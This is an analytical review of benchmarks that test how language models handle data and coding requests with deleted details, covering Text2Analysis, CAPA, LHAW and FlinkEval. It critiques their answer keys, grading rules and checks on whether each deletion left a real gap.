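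The insight scores are not very informative because GPT-4 passed only 9% of the complete requests for which its code ran, which left little room for the score to fall when parameters were removed. Ambiguity may partly explain the low scores, since a request can state every parameter on the list and still be open to interpretation. One of the seven patterns is a value that "significantly exceeds" all others, and the threshold is set in a function that He and colleagues wrote themselves. "Trend" and "monotonicity" are separate patterns, but "Does total increase over time?" could refer to either.

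The paper gives three conflicting pass rates for GPT-4 on forecasting. GPT-4's code ran for 14 of the 273 requests, an executable ratio of 5.13%. The main results table gives a pass rate of 35.71%, which would be 5 of those 14 programs, while the discussion of the main results gives 14%, which would be 2. The discussion of incomplete requests says that both the executable ratio and the pass rate are "below 1%". Two correct programs out of all 273 requests would be 0.7%, so the last two pass rates may describe the same two programs with different denominators. But the executable ratio can't be below 1%, because the paper's bar chart shows 8% for complete forecasting requests, 4% for those without a column and 3% for those without a time range.

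Whichever count is right, the forecasting results can't show the effect of a missing parameter, since GPT-4 failed on nearly all the complete requests too. Text2Analysis reports that in more than half of the cases GPT-4 passed wrong arguments to the forecasting library or invented arguments that the library doesn't have.

### A test of recommendation

Text2Analysis mentions that a system can respond to an incomplete request by recommending a way to complete it or by guiding the user to complete it. The paper tests only the first. It treats incomplete requests as a test of whether a model can, like an analyst, look at a table and suggest something sensible to compute. It therefore describes GPT-4's losses as a weakness in recommending columns, and proposes giving models more knowledge of which columns analysts usually choose.

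The prompts in Text2Analysis specify which libraries to use and how to format the result. The grader checks only that result, which must be a single variable in a fixed format. A reply that only asks a question fails because it contains no code. A reply that computes revenue and states its assumption gets the same score as one that computes revenue without stating it.

Asking questions would move the two metrics in opposite directions. Suppose that GPT-4 had answered the 145 complete chart requests as it did and asked a question in response to all 964 incomplete ones. Its executable code ratio for charts would have dropped from 80% to about 10%, but its pass rate would have risen from 54% to 86%, because the denominator of the pass rate excludes replies without code. Someone who saw only the executable code ratio would conclude that the model could hardly write code, while the pass rate alone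 would not show that it had left most of the requests unanswered.

A lower score on incomplete requests means GPT-4's choices matched the accepted analyses less often, though some of the unmatched choices may have been reasonable. Because the test gave no credit for detecting missing information and GPT-4 had no reason to ask about it, these results are not evidence that the model fails to detect such gaps or favors guessing over asking.

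### Newer models

The scores are now dated. Text2Analysis also tested StarChat, CodeGen2.5 and TAPEX, an older model trained to answer questions directly from tables, and all of them date from 2023 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published results for a newer model on the benchmark's incomplete requests.

The closest thing to a rerun is a test in *Table-Specialist* (Xing, October 2024), which presents a method for training models on table tasks. Xing used 271 questions from Text2Analysis and asked for code in SQL, R and Scala instead of Python. GPT-4 got 58.1% right in SQL, 38.2% in R and 25.8% in Scala. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.3% in SQL, and 46.5% after training with the new method. These figures can't be compared with the original ones because the languages and the selection of questions differ. Xing also gives no separate score for incomplete requests.

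Some of the Microsoft researchers behind Text2Analysis extended the idea of recommendation in *TablePilot* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system that receives a table with no request and proposes analyses of it, complete with code and results. In a sense, every parameter has been deleted. The best version, based on GPT-4o, reached a recall of 77% with its top five suggestions on the team's own dataset, compared with 52% for a simple baseline, and nearly all of its code ran. A system given no request can offer several analyses and let the user pick, but someone who asks which brand did best expects one answer.

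Larger table benchmarks have tended to avoid incomplete requests. *MMTU* (2025) combines 28,136 questions from 52 datasets and accepts only tasks with a unique correct answer. It used OpenAI's o4-mini to screen the questions and removed about 8% as ambiguous or wrongly answered. GPT-5 scored 69.6% on the remaining questions, against 50.7% for GPT-4o, so models got considerably better at working with tables after Text2Analysis. But because MMTU screens out ambiguous questions, its scores can't show whether models also got better at handling a missing parameter.

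If someone repeated the test, better coding skill would probably help more on complete requests than on those with a missing parameter. Many of GPT-4's forecasting failures came from not knowing the library, so a model that knows it should do much better when the request is complete. When a column has been deleted from the request, a model can improve only by better predicting which column the graders will accept, and how useful that is depends on where the accepted answers come from.

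## Recommended outputs: taking the accepted answers from earlier analyses

"Which brand did best in 2023?" has several defensible answers, so someone has to decide which ones a grader should accept. For this, He and colleagues chose the recommended list, which reuses earlier analyses of the same table if they can answer the shortened request. This takes less work than having experts write down every reading they can think of.

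Suppose the dealer's files hold four past analyses: total revenue by brand, units by brand, average sale by brand, and a chart of revenue by month. The first three can answer "Which brand did best in 2023?", so they are accepted answers. The monthly chart isn't, because it doesn't compare brands. If the question were "Which brand had the highest total in 2023?", the average would be excluded too. The paper doesn't explain who or what judged which analyses fit a question.

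The stated reason for trusting this material is that it was "filled in by real users or comes from real data" and so represents the most common analyses of the table. If most people who open a sales table add up revenue by brand, an assistant that does the same when a question is vague is at least making a common choice.

### Who made the earlier analyses

The lists in Text2Analysis consist of stored code and results from the same sources as its complete requests: hired experts, data analysis libraries, language models and an existing chart collection. Although the phrase "real users" may suggest otherwise, Text2Analysis has no logs of people asking an assistant questions and accepting or rejecting its answers.

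Library examples are written to show how a function works, so the column they use is weak evidence of what a table's owner would want. The team also changed parameters in this code to get more variety, and no user chose those new values. For the entries that language models wrote for new tables, "come from real data" means only that the table is real.

The charts are the most likely of the outputs to have come from users. He and colleagues say they took a "high-quality subset" of the charts in AnaMeta, but the paper they cite for it, *Table2Charts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020), describes a different dataset from the same Microsoft group. Both datasets contain charts from Excel files that the researchers found on the public web. *Table2Charts* reports 266,252 charts made from 165,214 tables, and *AnaMeta* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports 59,797 charts from 36,461 tables.

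The "real users" are people who once made a chart in a spreadsheet that ended up online. Nobody knows what they wanted to find out, and Zhou and colleagues warn that these users may not be experts in the finer points of charting. Still, they picked the columns and the chart type themselves, so the charts are real evidence of what people do with a table. That helps Text2Analysis, since about two thirds of its missing parameters are in chart requests. But the charts came without questions, so we can infer from a chart of revenue by brand that someone once wanted that chart, but not what the same person would have meant by "show me how the brands did".

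The charts also can't supply a missing aggregation, because Zhou and colleagues treated each chart as a plot of whole columns and ignored any summing or averaging. *AnaMeta*'s 23,728 pivot tables can, since a pivot table is a spreadsheet summary in which the user chooses both a column and a way to aggregate it. However, *AnaMeta* mentions using only the charts.

The Text2Analysis paper doesn't count the list entries by source, and it describes each item as a table, a request, code and a result, with no label for its source. Without that label, nobody can work out how often a model's output matches an entry that came from people and how often it matches one from another language model. A match with another model's entry is worth less, because two models trained on similar text may share a habit that the table's users don't have.

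### Does any match count?

The paper never says that the grader passed every reply that matched an entry in a list, though that would be the natural way to use one. It describes the lists in its account of data collection. Its definition of a pass requires an exact match with the result of "the annotated code" and doesn't mention lists.

The two rules can give very different scores. If a table has three sensible columns for the y-axis, all on the list, and a model picks one at random, it always passes under the first rule but only a third of the time under the second. GPT-4's lower scores on requests with a missing column could therefore mean that it chose columns nobody had charted, or only that it chose a different listed column from the one in the annotated code. The paper allows forecasts of a different length but mentions no similar allowance for columns, which suggests, but does not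 establish, that the grader accepted only one column.

### A history of 100 analyses

Suppose the dealer's company has 100 earlier analyses that compare brands: 60 by total revenue, 25 by units sold and 15 by average sale. A model receives the request "Which brand did best in 2023?" The table compares three ways to grade the model's reply.

| Reply | Share of history | Original reference only | Any listed answer | Credit equal to share |
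|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (total revenue) | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B (units) | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C (average sale) | 15% | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| "Best by which measure?" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A list without frequencies treats A and C as equally good, although the company's staff compared brands by revenue (A) four times as often as by average sale (C). Such a list gives full marks to a model that always answers A, one that picks among the three answers at random, and one that picks in proportion to the history. If the history reflects what people mean by the request, these models are right 60%, about 33%, and 44.5% (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²) of the time, respectively.

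In this example the list is even weaker than that, because it includes all three brands in the table. A model that ignored the data and named a brand at random would pass. A model that ranked brands by their largest single sale would also pass, because that also gives C, although nobody in the history ranked them that way. The grader could avoid this by comparing the full table of figures for each brand, or by checking which column the code used, as Text2Analysis does for charts.

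The chart data that He and colleagues used had already lost most of the information about how often people made each chart. Zhou and colleagues had merged identical charts of the same table, so if 60 people had made the same revenue chart from one table, the dataset would contain it once. Where many tables shared the same column names and types, they kept at most ten tables for each distinct chart. This was reasonable because 0.23% of the table layouts accounted for 20% of the tables, and duplicates could have leaked from their training data into their test data.

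Keeping the counts would not fully solve the problem, because one person can run many analyses. The 60 revenue analyses might be one accountant's weekly report, run 60 times.

### From "commonly done" to "acceptable here"

He and colleagues infer that an analysis is an acceptable answer to an incomplete request because people commonly do it. But even perfect counts of past analyses would show only how often people want each measure, while grading requires knowing how often they want it *when they leave it out of the request*. Suppose staff who want revenue or average sale leave the measure out only 10% of the time, while staff who want units leave it out 40% of the time, because on the shop floor "best" means most cars sold. Out of 100 requests in the usual proportions, an average of 6 would be incomplete requests for revenue, 10 for units and 1.5 for average sale. Units would then be the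 most likely meaning of an incomplete request, at 57%, although revenue is by far the most common analysis.

In a deletion test, the tester decides how often to delete each measure. If the tester deletes measures at the same rate from every kind of request, the deleted measures should follow the 60/25/15 split. A model can then score well by learning a pattern that the dealer's staff don't follow.

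The most likely meaning of a request may not be what this user meant. The list of accepted answers can show that an answer is a reasonable guess, which is enough if the assistant is offering suggestions, but not that the assistant may give the answer without saying it guessed.

The list may also omit good answers. When Zhou and colleagues tested their system for recommending charts, they declined to use the Excel data to calculate what proportion of its suggestions were good, because a chart that no user made may still be a good one. For example, the system suggested a pie chart of the shares for a table of student numbers. They considered the chart meaningful, but the person who made the spreadsheet had not drawn it.

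On the Excel data, the system's first suggestion matched a user's own chart about 44% of the time. On a separate set of 330 web tables, experts gave its first suggestion 4 or 5 points out of 5 in 675 of 990 ratings (68%). This gap suggests that many good charts are missing from the users' files, though it is not an exact measure of how many, because the tables differ.

Missing answers are most likely when a table has few earlier analyses, and most tables in these datasets have very few. Both chart datasets average about 1.6 charts per table. Since every table in the larger one has at least one chart and the average is 1.61, at least 39% of its tables have exactly one. For such a table, the "list" for a request with a deleted column contains only the original chart, so the test still has a single reference answer. The subset used in Text2Analysis may have more charts per table, but the benchmark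 as a whole has only two or three complete requests per table, spread over four kinds of task. That is probably too few to tell which analysis is most common.

One remedy is to pool similar tables. If a new table has columns called "brand", "revenue" and "units", thousands of other sales tables can show which of these columns people usually analyze. *AnaMeta* trained models to predict such choices. In 72% of cases, the best model's first pick was a column that users had measured, and in 91% it predicted their choice of aggregation, such as sum or average. A simple rule predicted the aggregation nearly as well, at 90.5%, so people seem to have much firmer habits about how to aggregate a column than about which column to analyze. Some of this may come from the software, because Excel's pivot tables add up numbers unless the user changes the setting. Either way, a default looks easier to justify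 for a missing aggregation than for a missing column.

### Using past queries as clues

Companies have logs of real database queries, and some systems use them as evidence of what an unclear question means. A tester can still compare these systems' output with a separate reference. Text2Analysis uses the earlier analyses as the answer key, so the test won't show if they are a poor guide to what users want.

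Baik, Jagadish and Li (2019), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap with SQL Query Logs in Natural Language Interfaces*, built TEMPLAR, an add-on for systems that turn questions into SQL. One of their examples shows why raw frequency is a bad guide. In the query log of a database of academic papers, 25 queries list journal names, 5 list titles of papers published after a certain year, and 3 list titles of papers in a certain journal. A user asks for "all papers from TKDE after 1995", where TKDE is a journal. The system must match "papers" to either the column of paper titles or the column of journal names. Journal names are the more common output, by 25 queries to 8, but the user wants paper titles.

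TEMPLAR instead breaks each logged query into fragments, such as "output the title" or "filter by year", and counts how often two fragments occur together. It scores a pair of fragments with the Dice coefficient:

Dice(*a*, *b*) = 2 × *n*(*a*, *b*) / (*n*(*a*) + *n*(*b*))

Here *n*(*a*) is the number of queries that contain fragment *a*, and *n*(*a*, *b*) is the number that contain both. Titles appear in 8 queries, the year filter in 5, and the two together in 5, so their score is 10/13, or 0.77. No query both outputs journal names and filters by year, so that pair scores 0. TEMPLAR combines these scores with a measure of word similarity and picks titles.

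The same method could help with the dealer's question if the rest of the request contained a clue. If analyses by units usually cover one month and analyses by revenue usually cover a year, "in 2023" would suggest that the dealer means revenue. When the remaining words fit every measure equally well, TEMPLAR can use only the overall pattern of the log.

TEMPLAR raised the share of questions that one system translated correctly from 32% to 76% on the academic database, from 54% to 85% on a database of business reviews, and from 27% to 65% on one about films. These gains are partly due to favorable conditions, since the researchers had split the questions into keywords by hand for this system. A second system, which had to split them itself, gained only 6 to 12 points. Instead of a real log, Baik and colleagues used three quarters of each benchmark's own queries and tested on the remaining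 quarter, which guaranteed that the log resembled the test. They also removed a few questions that were too complex or that even a human annotator found ambiguous. The results therefore show that a log can help a system with questions a person would understand, but not that it can settle an ambiguous one like "Which brand did best?"

*TailorSQL* (Vaidya, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a large language model. The system writes short hints from past queries, each with a count of how often the pattern occurred. In one example, a user asks for the name of the venue with the most events. A hint shows that six past queries grouped venues by ID number, and the model does the same. This is correct because two venues may have the same name. Without the hint, the model groups by name and would merge them. The count serves only as evidence, because the model can ignore a hint.

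TailorSQL was 11 to 23 percentage points more accurate than the next best method on three benchmarks, though only part of this gain came from the hints. Removing only the hints lowered accuracy from 44.9% to 38.2% on one benchmark. As with TEMPLAR, the log was simulated, this time from half of each benchmark's queries.

The hints in this experiment covered how to join tables, filter rows and group them, but not which column past queries had added up or averaged. For the dealer's question, TailorSQL's hints could have shown the model that people usually group sales by brand, but not whether they usually look at revenue or units. Vaidya and colleagues say other kinds of hint would be easy to add.

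They also point out that the queries in such logs come mostly from reporting tools, data pipelines and other software, and only a small fraction come from questions in ordinary language. Such a log would give heavy weight to the accountant's automatic weekly report. Past queries can also mislead when people's needs change. When the test switched to questions about tables that the log didn't cover, TailorSQL did worse than a plain system without the log. To deal with this, the researchers collect a thumbs up or down after each answer and switch to whichever system has the better recent ratings. This helps when the log has become useless in general, but not when a user means something unusual by a single question.

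### The same user's earlier sessions

An assistant that knows what this dealer meant last time has better evidence than one that knows only the whole company's habits. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use such evidence. Its benchmark, CAPA, covers general programming rather than tables, but it is also made by deleting information. The researchers start from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests, and remove or obscure details that the program needs.

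CAPA's new feature is that each simulated user leaves out the same kinds of detail every time and always means the same thing. One user might say "normalize" and always mean z-scores (distances from the average in standard deviations), while a model might assume rescaling to the range 0 to 1. CAPA has 60 combinations of a user profile and a pair of such habits, with ten sessions for each. The model can read the first five sessions, in which the user eventually got the right program, and is tested on the other five, for a total of 300 test sessions. The model has up to eight replies per test session, and in each it can ask the simulated user a question or submit code, which the grader runs on hidden tests and compares with the reference solution. CAPA accepts only what this user meant, even if other readings are defensible, whereas a recommended list grades for common practice.

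The researchers tested 12 models with and without the user's earlier sessions. On average, the sessions raised the share of tasks solved within eight replies by 6.8 percentage points, and the share solved with the first reply by 15.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 did best. With the sessions, the share it solved with its first reply rose from 24% to 60%, but the share it solved overall rose only from 88% to 90%. The sessions mostly saved the user from having to explain. First replies could still improve a lot, since the two models the researchers checked on the original, complete tasks solved about 90% of them with their first reply.

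Only some of these gains come from knowing the user. As a control, the researchers gave three models the same number of sessions from *other* users. In another test, a language model first checked whether the user's own sessions settled the new request, then either pointed to the most useful session or noted what was still unclear. The table shows the share of tasks solved with the first reply.

| Model | No history | Other users' sessions | Same user's sessions | Same user's sessions, with check |
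|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

For GPT-5.5, other users' sessions provided nearly the whole gain. The user's own sessions added 2 points, or 6 sessions out of 300, which could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 gained 12 points from having the right user's sessions, which is too much to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5 scored 2.3% without history but solved 74% of these tasks in the end, so it probably tended to open with a question, which counts as a failure on this measure. Seeing any finished sessions may have made it more likely to submit code.

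The control may also understate the value of knowing the user. CAPA gives each user two of only six types of habit, so about six in ten of the other users share at least one type with the user being tested. Unless the researchers excluded those users, which they don't mention doing, some of the "strangers" had similar habits.

Real people are less consistent than CAPA's users. A dealer might mean revenue when preparing the accounts and units when ordering stock. After five sessions about the accounts, the assistant would choose the wrong column for a stock order, and with more confidence than before.

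## Choosing what to delete and checking that it leaves a gap

Even a careful list of accepted answers is of little use if the deletion left nothing to guess. Text2Analysis uses a language model to rewrite the requests and reports no table-by-table check that something was left to guess. Later benchmarks remove details in other ways, and some test whether the removal left a gap.

### Cutting by hand

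Many assistants call *tools*, ready-made functions such as a weather service that takes the name of a place and returns a forecast. The values a tool needs, its arguments, correspond to the parameters of a data request. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called FAIL-TaLMs. The team collected 906 tools and had GPT-4o write queries that call for them, which people then checked, giving 575 complete queries. The team then deleted arguments by hand, so that "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" Some queries had more than one argument to delete, so this produced 599 incomplete queries.

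An editor who has the tool's list of arguments knows exactly which one has lost its value and can keep the sentence natural, but a person has to work on every query. A deletion can also fail to leave a gap, because GPT-4o wrote the tools' code under instructions to include default values. In the published example, a tool for Belgian train times, the departure board requires a station but treats the date and time as optional. Deleting the station therefore leaves a gap, but the tool may just use its default if the date is deleted.

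Treviño and colleagues asked each model whether the query gave it enough information, and counted both "no" and "I don't know" as detecting the gap. Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 42% of the gaps, GPT-4o 18% and the largest Llama 3 model 11%. Claude flagged only 6% of the complete queries. Deleting information reduced the share of queries solved from 67% to 31% for Claude and from 68% to 36% for GPT-4o. When a person was available to answer questions, both solved 61%.

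GPT-4o marked a third of the incomplete queries as having enough information, and its responses to them passed. One such query was "How is the stock performance today?", from which the editor had removed the company. A model may take this to mean the S&P 500, the usual benchmark for the US market. The grader, also GPT-4o, was given the query, the tools' outputs and the response, but no reference answer, so a report on the S&P 500 could pass even though the original query named a company. Some of these passes may come from cases where a convention or default supplied the missing detail, and others from guesses that the grader accepted as plausible, but the scores don't separate the two.

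### Cutting with a language model

*ASKTOACT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) automated the work. It started from existing collections in which each query comes with the tool calls that solve it, so a program can read off every value the query supplies. The program picks values at random, at one of four levels: none, one value from one call, several values from one call, or values from several calls. GPT-4 then either removes each chosen value from the query or replaces it with a more abstract term, whichever suits the sentence. In the dealer's question, it might drop "revenue" or change it to "performance". Its instructions are to change nothing else and to record the old and new wording of each value. The old value later serves as the correct answer to a clarification question.

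This produced 3,684 queries with little human effort. Of these, 296 are intact and can serve as control requests, while 1,892 have lost values from several calls. To make sure that each edit changed something, the researchers measured how similar the old and new wording were in meaning and discarded queries that scored above 0.85 (1 means identical). But an edit can change the wording without leaving a gap. Replacing "in 2023" with "in a certain year" might well pass this check, yet the answer from the dealer's table is still A. Random selection makes such cases more likely because no step tests whether a value affects the result.

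A language model also makes mistakes when editing. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, had GPT-5-mini delete one requirement from each of about 1,200 programming problems and revised its instructions until most of the edits passed a second model's check. Even then, the second model judged that only 85% to 89% of the edits had removed exactly one requirement and changed nothing else.

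Zhang and colleagues made their queries mainly to train a small model, Llama-2-7B, to ask better questions. In the simplest of their three tests, training raised the share of missing values the model obtained from a simulated user from 80% to only 84%. The model's efficiency, a measure of how many rounds of questions succeeded, rose from 22% to 71%, so it mostly learned to waste fewer questions. GPT-4o obtained 90% of the values with an efficiency of 68%. Errors in the deletions matter more in training than in testing, because a model trained on a query that has lost a value that made no difference learns to ask about it anyway.

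### Editing templates

*ODUTQA-MDC* builds its property dataset from question templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills with values from the database. Each template has a matching SQL template, so the researchers could trace every blank to the part of the query it fills: SELECT, which names the columns to return, FROM, which names the table, or WHERE, which sets conditions on the rows. They then changed the question but not the SQL. For SELECT, they replaced a column name with a vague phrase, so a question about the "green coverage ratio" became "how is the environment?" For FROM, they omitted the city or district, misspelled it, or mismatched the two. For WHERE, they shortened the names of projects and companies. Only omitting the city or district is a deletion in the sense used here.

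Omitting the city matters in this dataset because it has 209 tables, most of which cover a single city. The dealer has only one table, so no equivalent omission is possible there.

Once the templates exist, generating more questions takes almost no extra work. The researchers expanded 76 usable templates into 222, generated 63,496 questions and kept 25,105, including 5,095 complete ones and 12,118 with several problems at once. Reviewers read two questions per template, or about 444 in all, and revised the template until both were sound. This check catches faults in the template but not faults that depend on the values filled in. For example, if only one city has a district with a given name, leaving out the city removes no information. A language model then reworded the questions, using a list of forbidden column names so that it could not put the deleted detail back. Other LLM-based procedures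 could easily adopt that precaution.

Uniform templates can make gaps too easy to spot. A small classifier trained on the dataset recognized unclear SELECT requests with 99.8% accuracy, probably because it had learned the stock phrases. Five large language models did much worse at finding the problems with the table and the conditions. On questions with mixed problems, they got every label right in only 38% to 61% of cases when the simulated user gave standard replies. With Qwen3 32B, a system that asked about the problems it found before answering returned the right result 57% of the time, compared with 24% for an older system that answered immediately. The two systems differ in other ways too, so asking questions may not account for the whole gain.

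### A ladder of detail

A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether a model fails because a detail is missing or because the wording changed. Gliozzo, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues address this in *FlinkEval* (2026) by writing each request at seven levels of detail. Their benchmark has 3,903 requests for Flink, which runs SQL on data that keeps arriving, such as records of ads shown to users.

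At the top level, the dealer's question would read "Add up `revenue` for each `brand` in `sales` for 2023 and return the brand with the largest total." The second level replaces the column names with everyday words, and the third paraphrases the whole request, both without dropping anything. The bottom level is a short business request, such as "Which brand is doing best?" The three levels above it add one, two or three clues to that request. A language model with access to the reference query ranks the clues by usefulness.

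GPT-6-Astra wrote SQL for 600 questions at all seven levels. A panel of three language models graded each query twice, once on whether it matches what the user meant, as shown by the reference query, and once on whether it fits any reasonable reading of the request.

| Request | Fits the intended meaning | Fits a reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every detail, with column names | 79.5% | 79.7% |
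| Every detail, in everyday names | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Every detail, paraphrased | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Short request with three clues | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Short request with two clues | 46.3% | 74.2% |
| Short request with one clue | 40.2% | 73.2% |
| Short request alone | 27.0% | 74.8% |

Rewording a request without removing information lowers the score by at most 1.5 points, so wording alone is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 50. The second column of scores hardly changes. GPT-6-Astra kept writing competent SQL, but for a question the user may not have had in mind. Execution errors didn't reveal these failures either, since the share of queries that failed to run was about 21% at both the top and bottom levels.

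The same questions appear at every level, which allows the paired comparison that Text2Analysis lacked. However, the ladder does not control which details go missing. The short requests average 24 words, compared with 50 for the full ones, and omit several details at once, with no record of which ones the context could supply. Gliozzo and colleagues therefore don't attribute the fall to any single omission. The panel is another weakness, because GPT-6-Astra was one of its three members and nobody compared the "reasonable reading" grades with human judgments.

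### Running the task to see whether the loss matters

Unlike these procedures, LHAW tests whether each cut changed what a model can do. Pu and colleagues developed this method to remove information from the instructions of long agent tasks. A typical task is to find two files on a company server, work out each employee's pay and save the result as a spreadsheet.

A language model first splits the instructions into small pieces of information and rates each one as 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. *Criticality* is how badly the task would go with the wrong value, and *guessability* is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The product ranks the pieces:

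priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required output file name gets the top priority of 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent cannot look up the right one. An input file name gets 0.5, because the agent can find it by looking in the folder. The model then deletes one or two high-priority pieces of information.

Next, an agent attempts each shortened task three times with nobody to ask, and the researchers compare which of the task's checkpoints it passed at the end of each run. They sort the deletions into four categories. From 13 office tasks they made 233 deletions, with this result:

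| Category | What the runs showed | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No run succeeded | 146 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the runs ended differently | 54 |
| Benign | Every run succeeded | 15 |
| New task | No run succeeded, but all reached the same answer, and a judge model found that it fulfilled the shortened instructions | 18 |

Of the 233 deletions, 87 (37%) either did not reliably stop the agent or turned the task into a different one, even though a model had selected them for importance. A benchmark that skips this step and picks its deletions at random may well do worse. Pu and colleagues discard the tasks that became different ones, such as a search for users that has lost its age range. They keep some of the benign cases, which show whether an agent interrupts people needlessly. The released set has 285 tasks from three benchmarks: 121 outcome-critical,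 94 divergent and 70 benign.

They also replaced the same details with vague phrases, which made 173 of 229 tasks (76%) outcome-critical, compared with 63% for deletion. A benchmark that uses both methods, as Zhang and colleagues' does, therefore mixes gaps of different difficulty.

The categories predict results well on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. With complete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task used for the outcome-critical cases in at least one of three attempts. After the deletion, it solved 14% of them, or 70% when it could ask a simulated user. It still solved 90% of the benign cases without asking.

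The label "outcome-critical" is less informative on the office tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54% of the cases with that label when the instructions were complete, 7% after the deletion and only 20% when it could ask questions. Pu and colleagues chose these tasks because models got at least halfway through them on average, but no reference model finished 4 of the 13, even with complete instructions. An agent that can't do a task with complete instructions will also fail when some are missing, so almost any deletion from those four tasks looks critical.

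With only three runs, a divergent case can also be mislabeled as outcome-critical, since an agent that would succeed 30% of the time fails all three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The label also depends on the agent. On the outcome-critical cases from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

### Making sure the complete task was solvable

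A model may fail an incomplete request because of the gap or because the task was too hard anyway. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) screened out tasks that were too hard. They took database questions from *BIRD-INTERACT*, each with several planted gaps, and generated the user's answer to every gap that could affect the result. They then wrote a made-up conversation in which the agent had already asked about each of these gaps and received the answers. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, continued the conversation and wrote its SQL. A question stayed in the test only if the result was correct.

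The filter kept 171 of 300 questions from the smaller version of the benchmark and 225 of 600 from the larger one. On the rest, the agent failed even when given everything the annotators thought it needed. Without the filter, a test would have counted many of those failures as poor handling of missing information. The filter probably also removes some questions that have a faulty reference query or are missing other information that nobody had annotated.

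But it tests only half of what a deletion test needs. Success with every answer supplied shows that the answers are enough, not that the model needed them. On the 171 questions, which have 3.6 annotated gaps on average, the agent got 23% right in a single attempt with no chance to ask. If each gap had two equally plausible readings, guessing would get all of them right only about one time in ten. Either some gaps did not really leave the answer open, or the agent's default choices often matched the annotators'. When the agent was free to ask, it got 74% right, but for more than half of those correct answers it had not asked about every gap.

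A tester can cover both halves by running the same model with and without the detail:

| | Right with the detail | Wrong with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong without it** | The gap probably caused the failure | The task was too hard anyway |
| **Right without it** | The context supplied the detail, or the model guessed well | Chance, or the detail misled the model |

The result holds only for the model that took the test. Claude Opus 4.8 can solve the 171 questions when fully informed, but a weaker model will fail some of them even with full information. To attribute the weaker model's failures to the missing parameter, the tester would have to run the filter again with that model.

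### When the model remembers the original

A model that saw the complete question in training can fill the gap from memory. HumanEval's 164 problems have been public since 2021, and Akli and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% to 18% of the set overlaps with common training data. When they deleted one requirement, scores on HumanEval fell by an average of 11.8 points across ten models. They regard this drop as a lower bound because of the overlap.

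They tried to detect memory by paraphrasing each problem twice, once with the original function name and once with a new one, and the results were mixed. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B dropped 3 points with the paraphrase alone and a further 9 with the new names, as one would expect if the name had triggered a remembered solution. Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing from the paraphrase and 7 points from the new names. But StarCoder2-15B lost 11 points from the paraphrase and almost nothing from the new names, and CodeLlama-34B recovered a little with the new names. A drop after renaming also doesn't prove that the model remembered anything, because a name carries information. A programmer can tell more or less what the function does from the name `intersperse`, and slightly less from its replacement, `place_between`.

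Data benchmarks face the same risk, since the questions and reference queries of BIRD and Spider have been online for years. A model that remembers the full question behind "Which school did best?" may pick the right column without reading the request closely. One defense is to change the data as well as the question. Li and colleagues replaced one column with two similar ones for their Spider questions, so a remembered query refers to a column that no longer exists. Replacing the dealer's `revenue` column with `gross_revenue` and `net_revenue` would do the same, but it would create a vague term instead of a missing detail. Changing the numbers so that the old answer is wrong keeps the missing detail.

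### When the context still contains the detail

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that inserts a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. In the study by Akli and colleagues, the shortened version says only to insert the number into the list. But the problem still includes an example where inserting 4 turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 4, 2, 4, 3, which shows where the number goes.

Missing details are easier to recover from longer descriptions. The same team made the same kind of deletion in 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with long descriptions, explicit limits and several worked examples. Scores fell by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 11.8 on HumanEval. One of these problems asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. The deletion removed "distinct positive", but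 a careful reader can restore both words. If negative numbers were allowed, there would be no smallest sum. If repeats were allowed, the answer for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4 would be 5, the sum of five ones, but the worked example gives 18.

A data request can also reveal the deleted detail elsewhere in its text. In one example, Pu and colleagues started with an instruction to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates "to calculate the total earnings for each employee", and to save a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". They deleted the phrase about calculating earnings and expected the agent to ask what it should calculate, but the agent can infer this from the column name "Total Earnings". They instruct the model that makes the deletions to remove every occurrence of a detail, but the same detail can remain in different wording.

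For a request about a table, the deleted detail may still appear in the column names and descriptions, sample rows, earlier messages, or any notes on how the company defines its figures. If those notes say that the dealer ranks brands by revenue, deleting "revenue" from the question leaves no gap.

### When the score goes up

On LiveCodeBench, deleting a requirement fixed some answers and broke others, so the small net drop in correct answers understates how many changed. Claude Sonnet 4 went from wrong to right on 54 problems and from right to wrong on 69. The ten models averaged 29 and 39, respectively.

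Akli and colleagues attribute many of the gains to the removal of text that had misled the model. In one problem, a traveler has to visit every city on a road network by the shortest route. The correct method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path from the starting city. Given the full text, a model subtracted the longest single road instead, but it used the correct method when the limit on road lengths was deleted. The researchers suggest that the limit, together with a warning about large numbers, had steered the model toward the wrong shortcut. They sorted Claude's 54 gains by cause and linked all but four to the deleted text.

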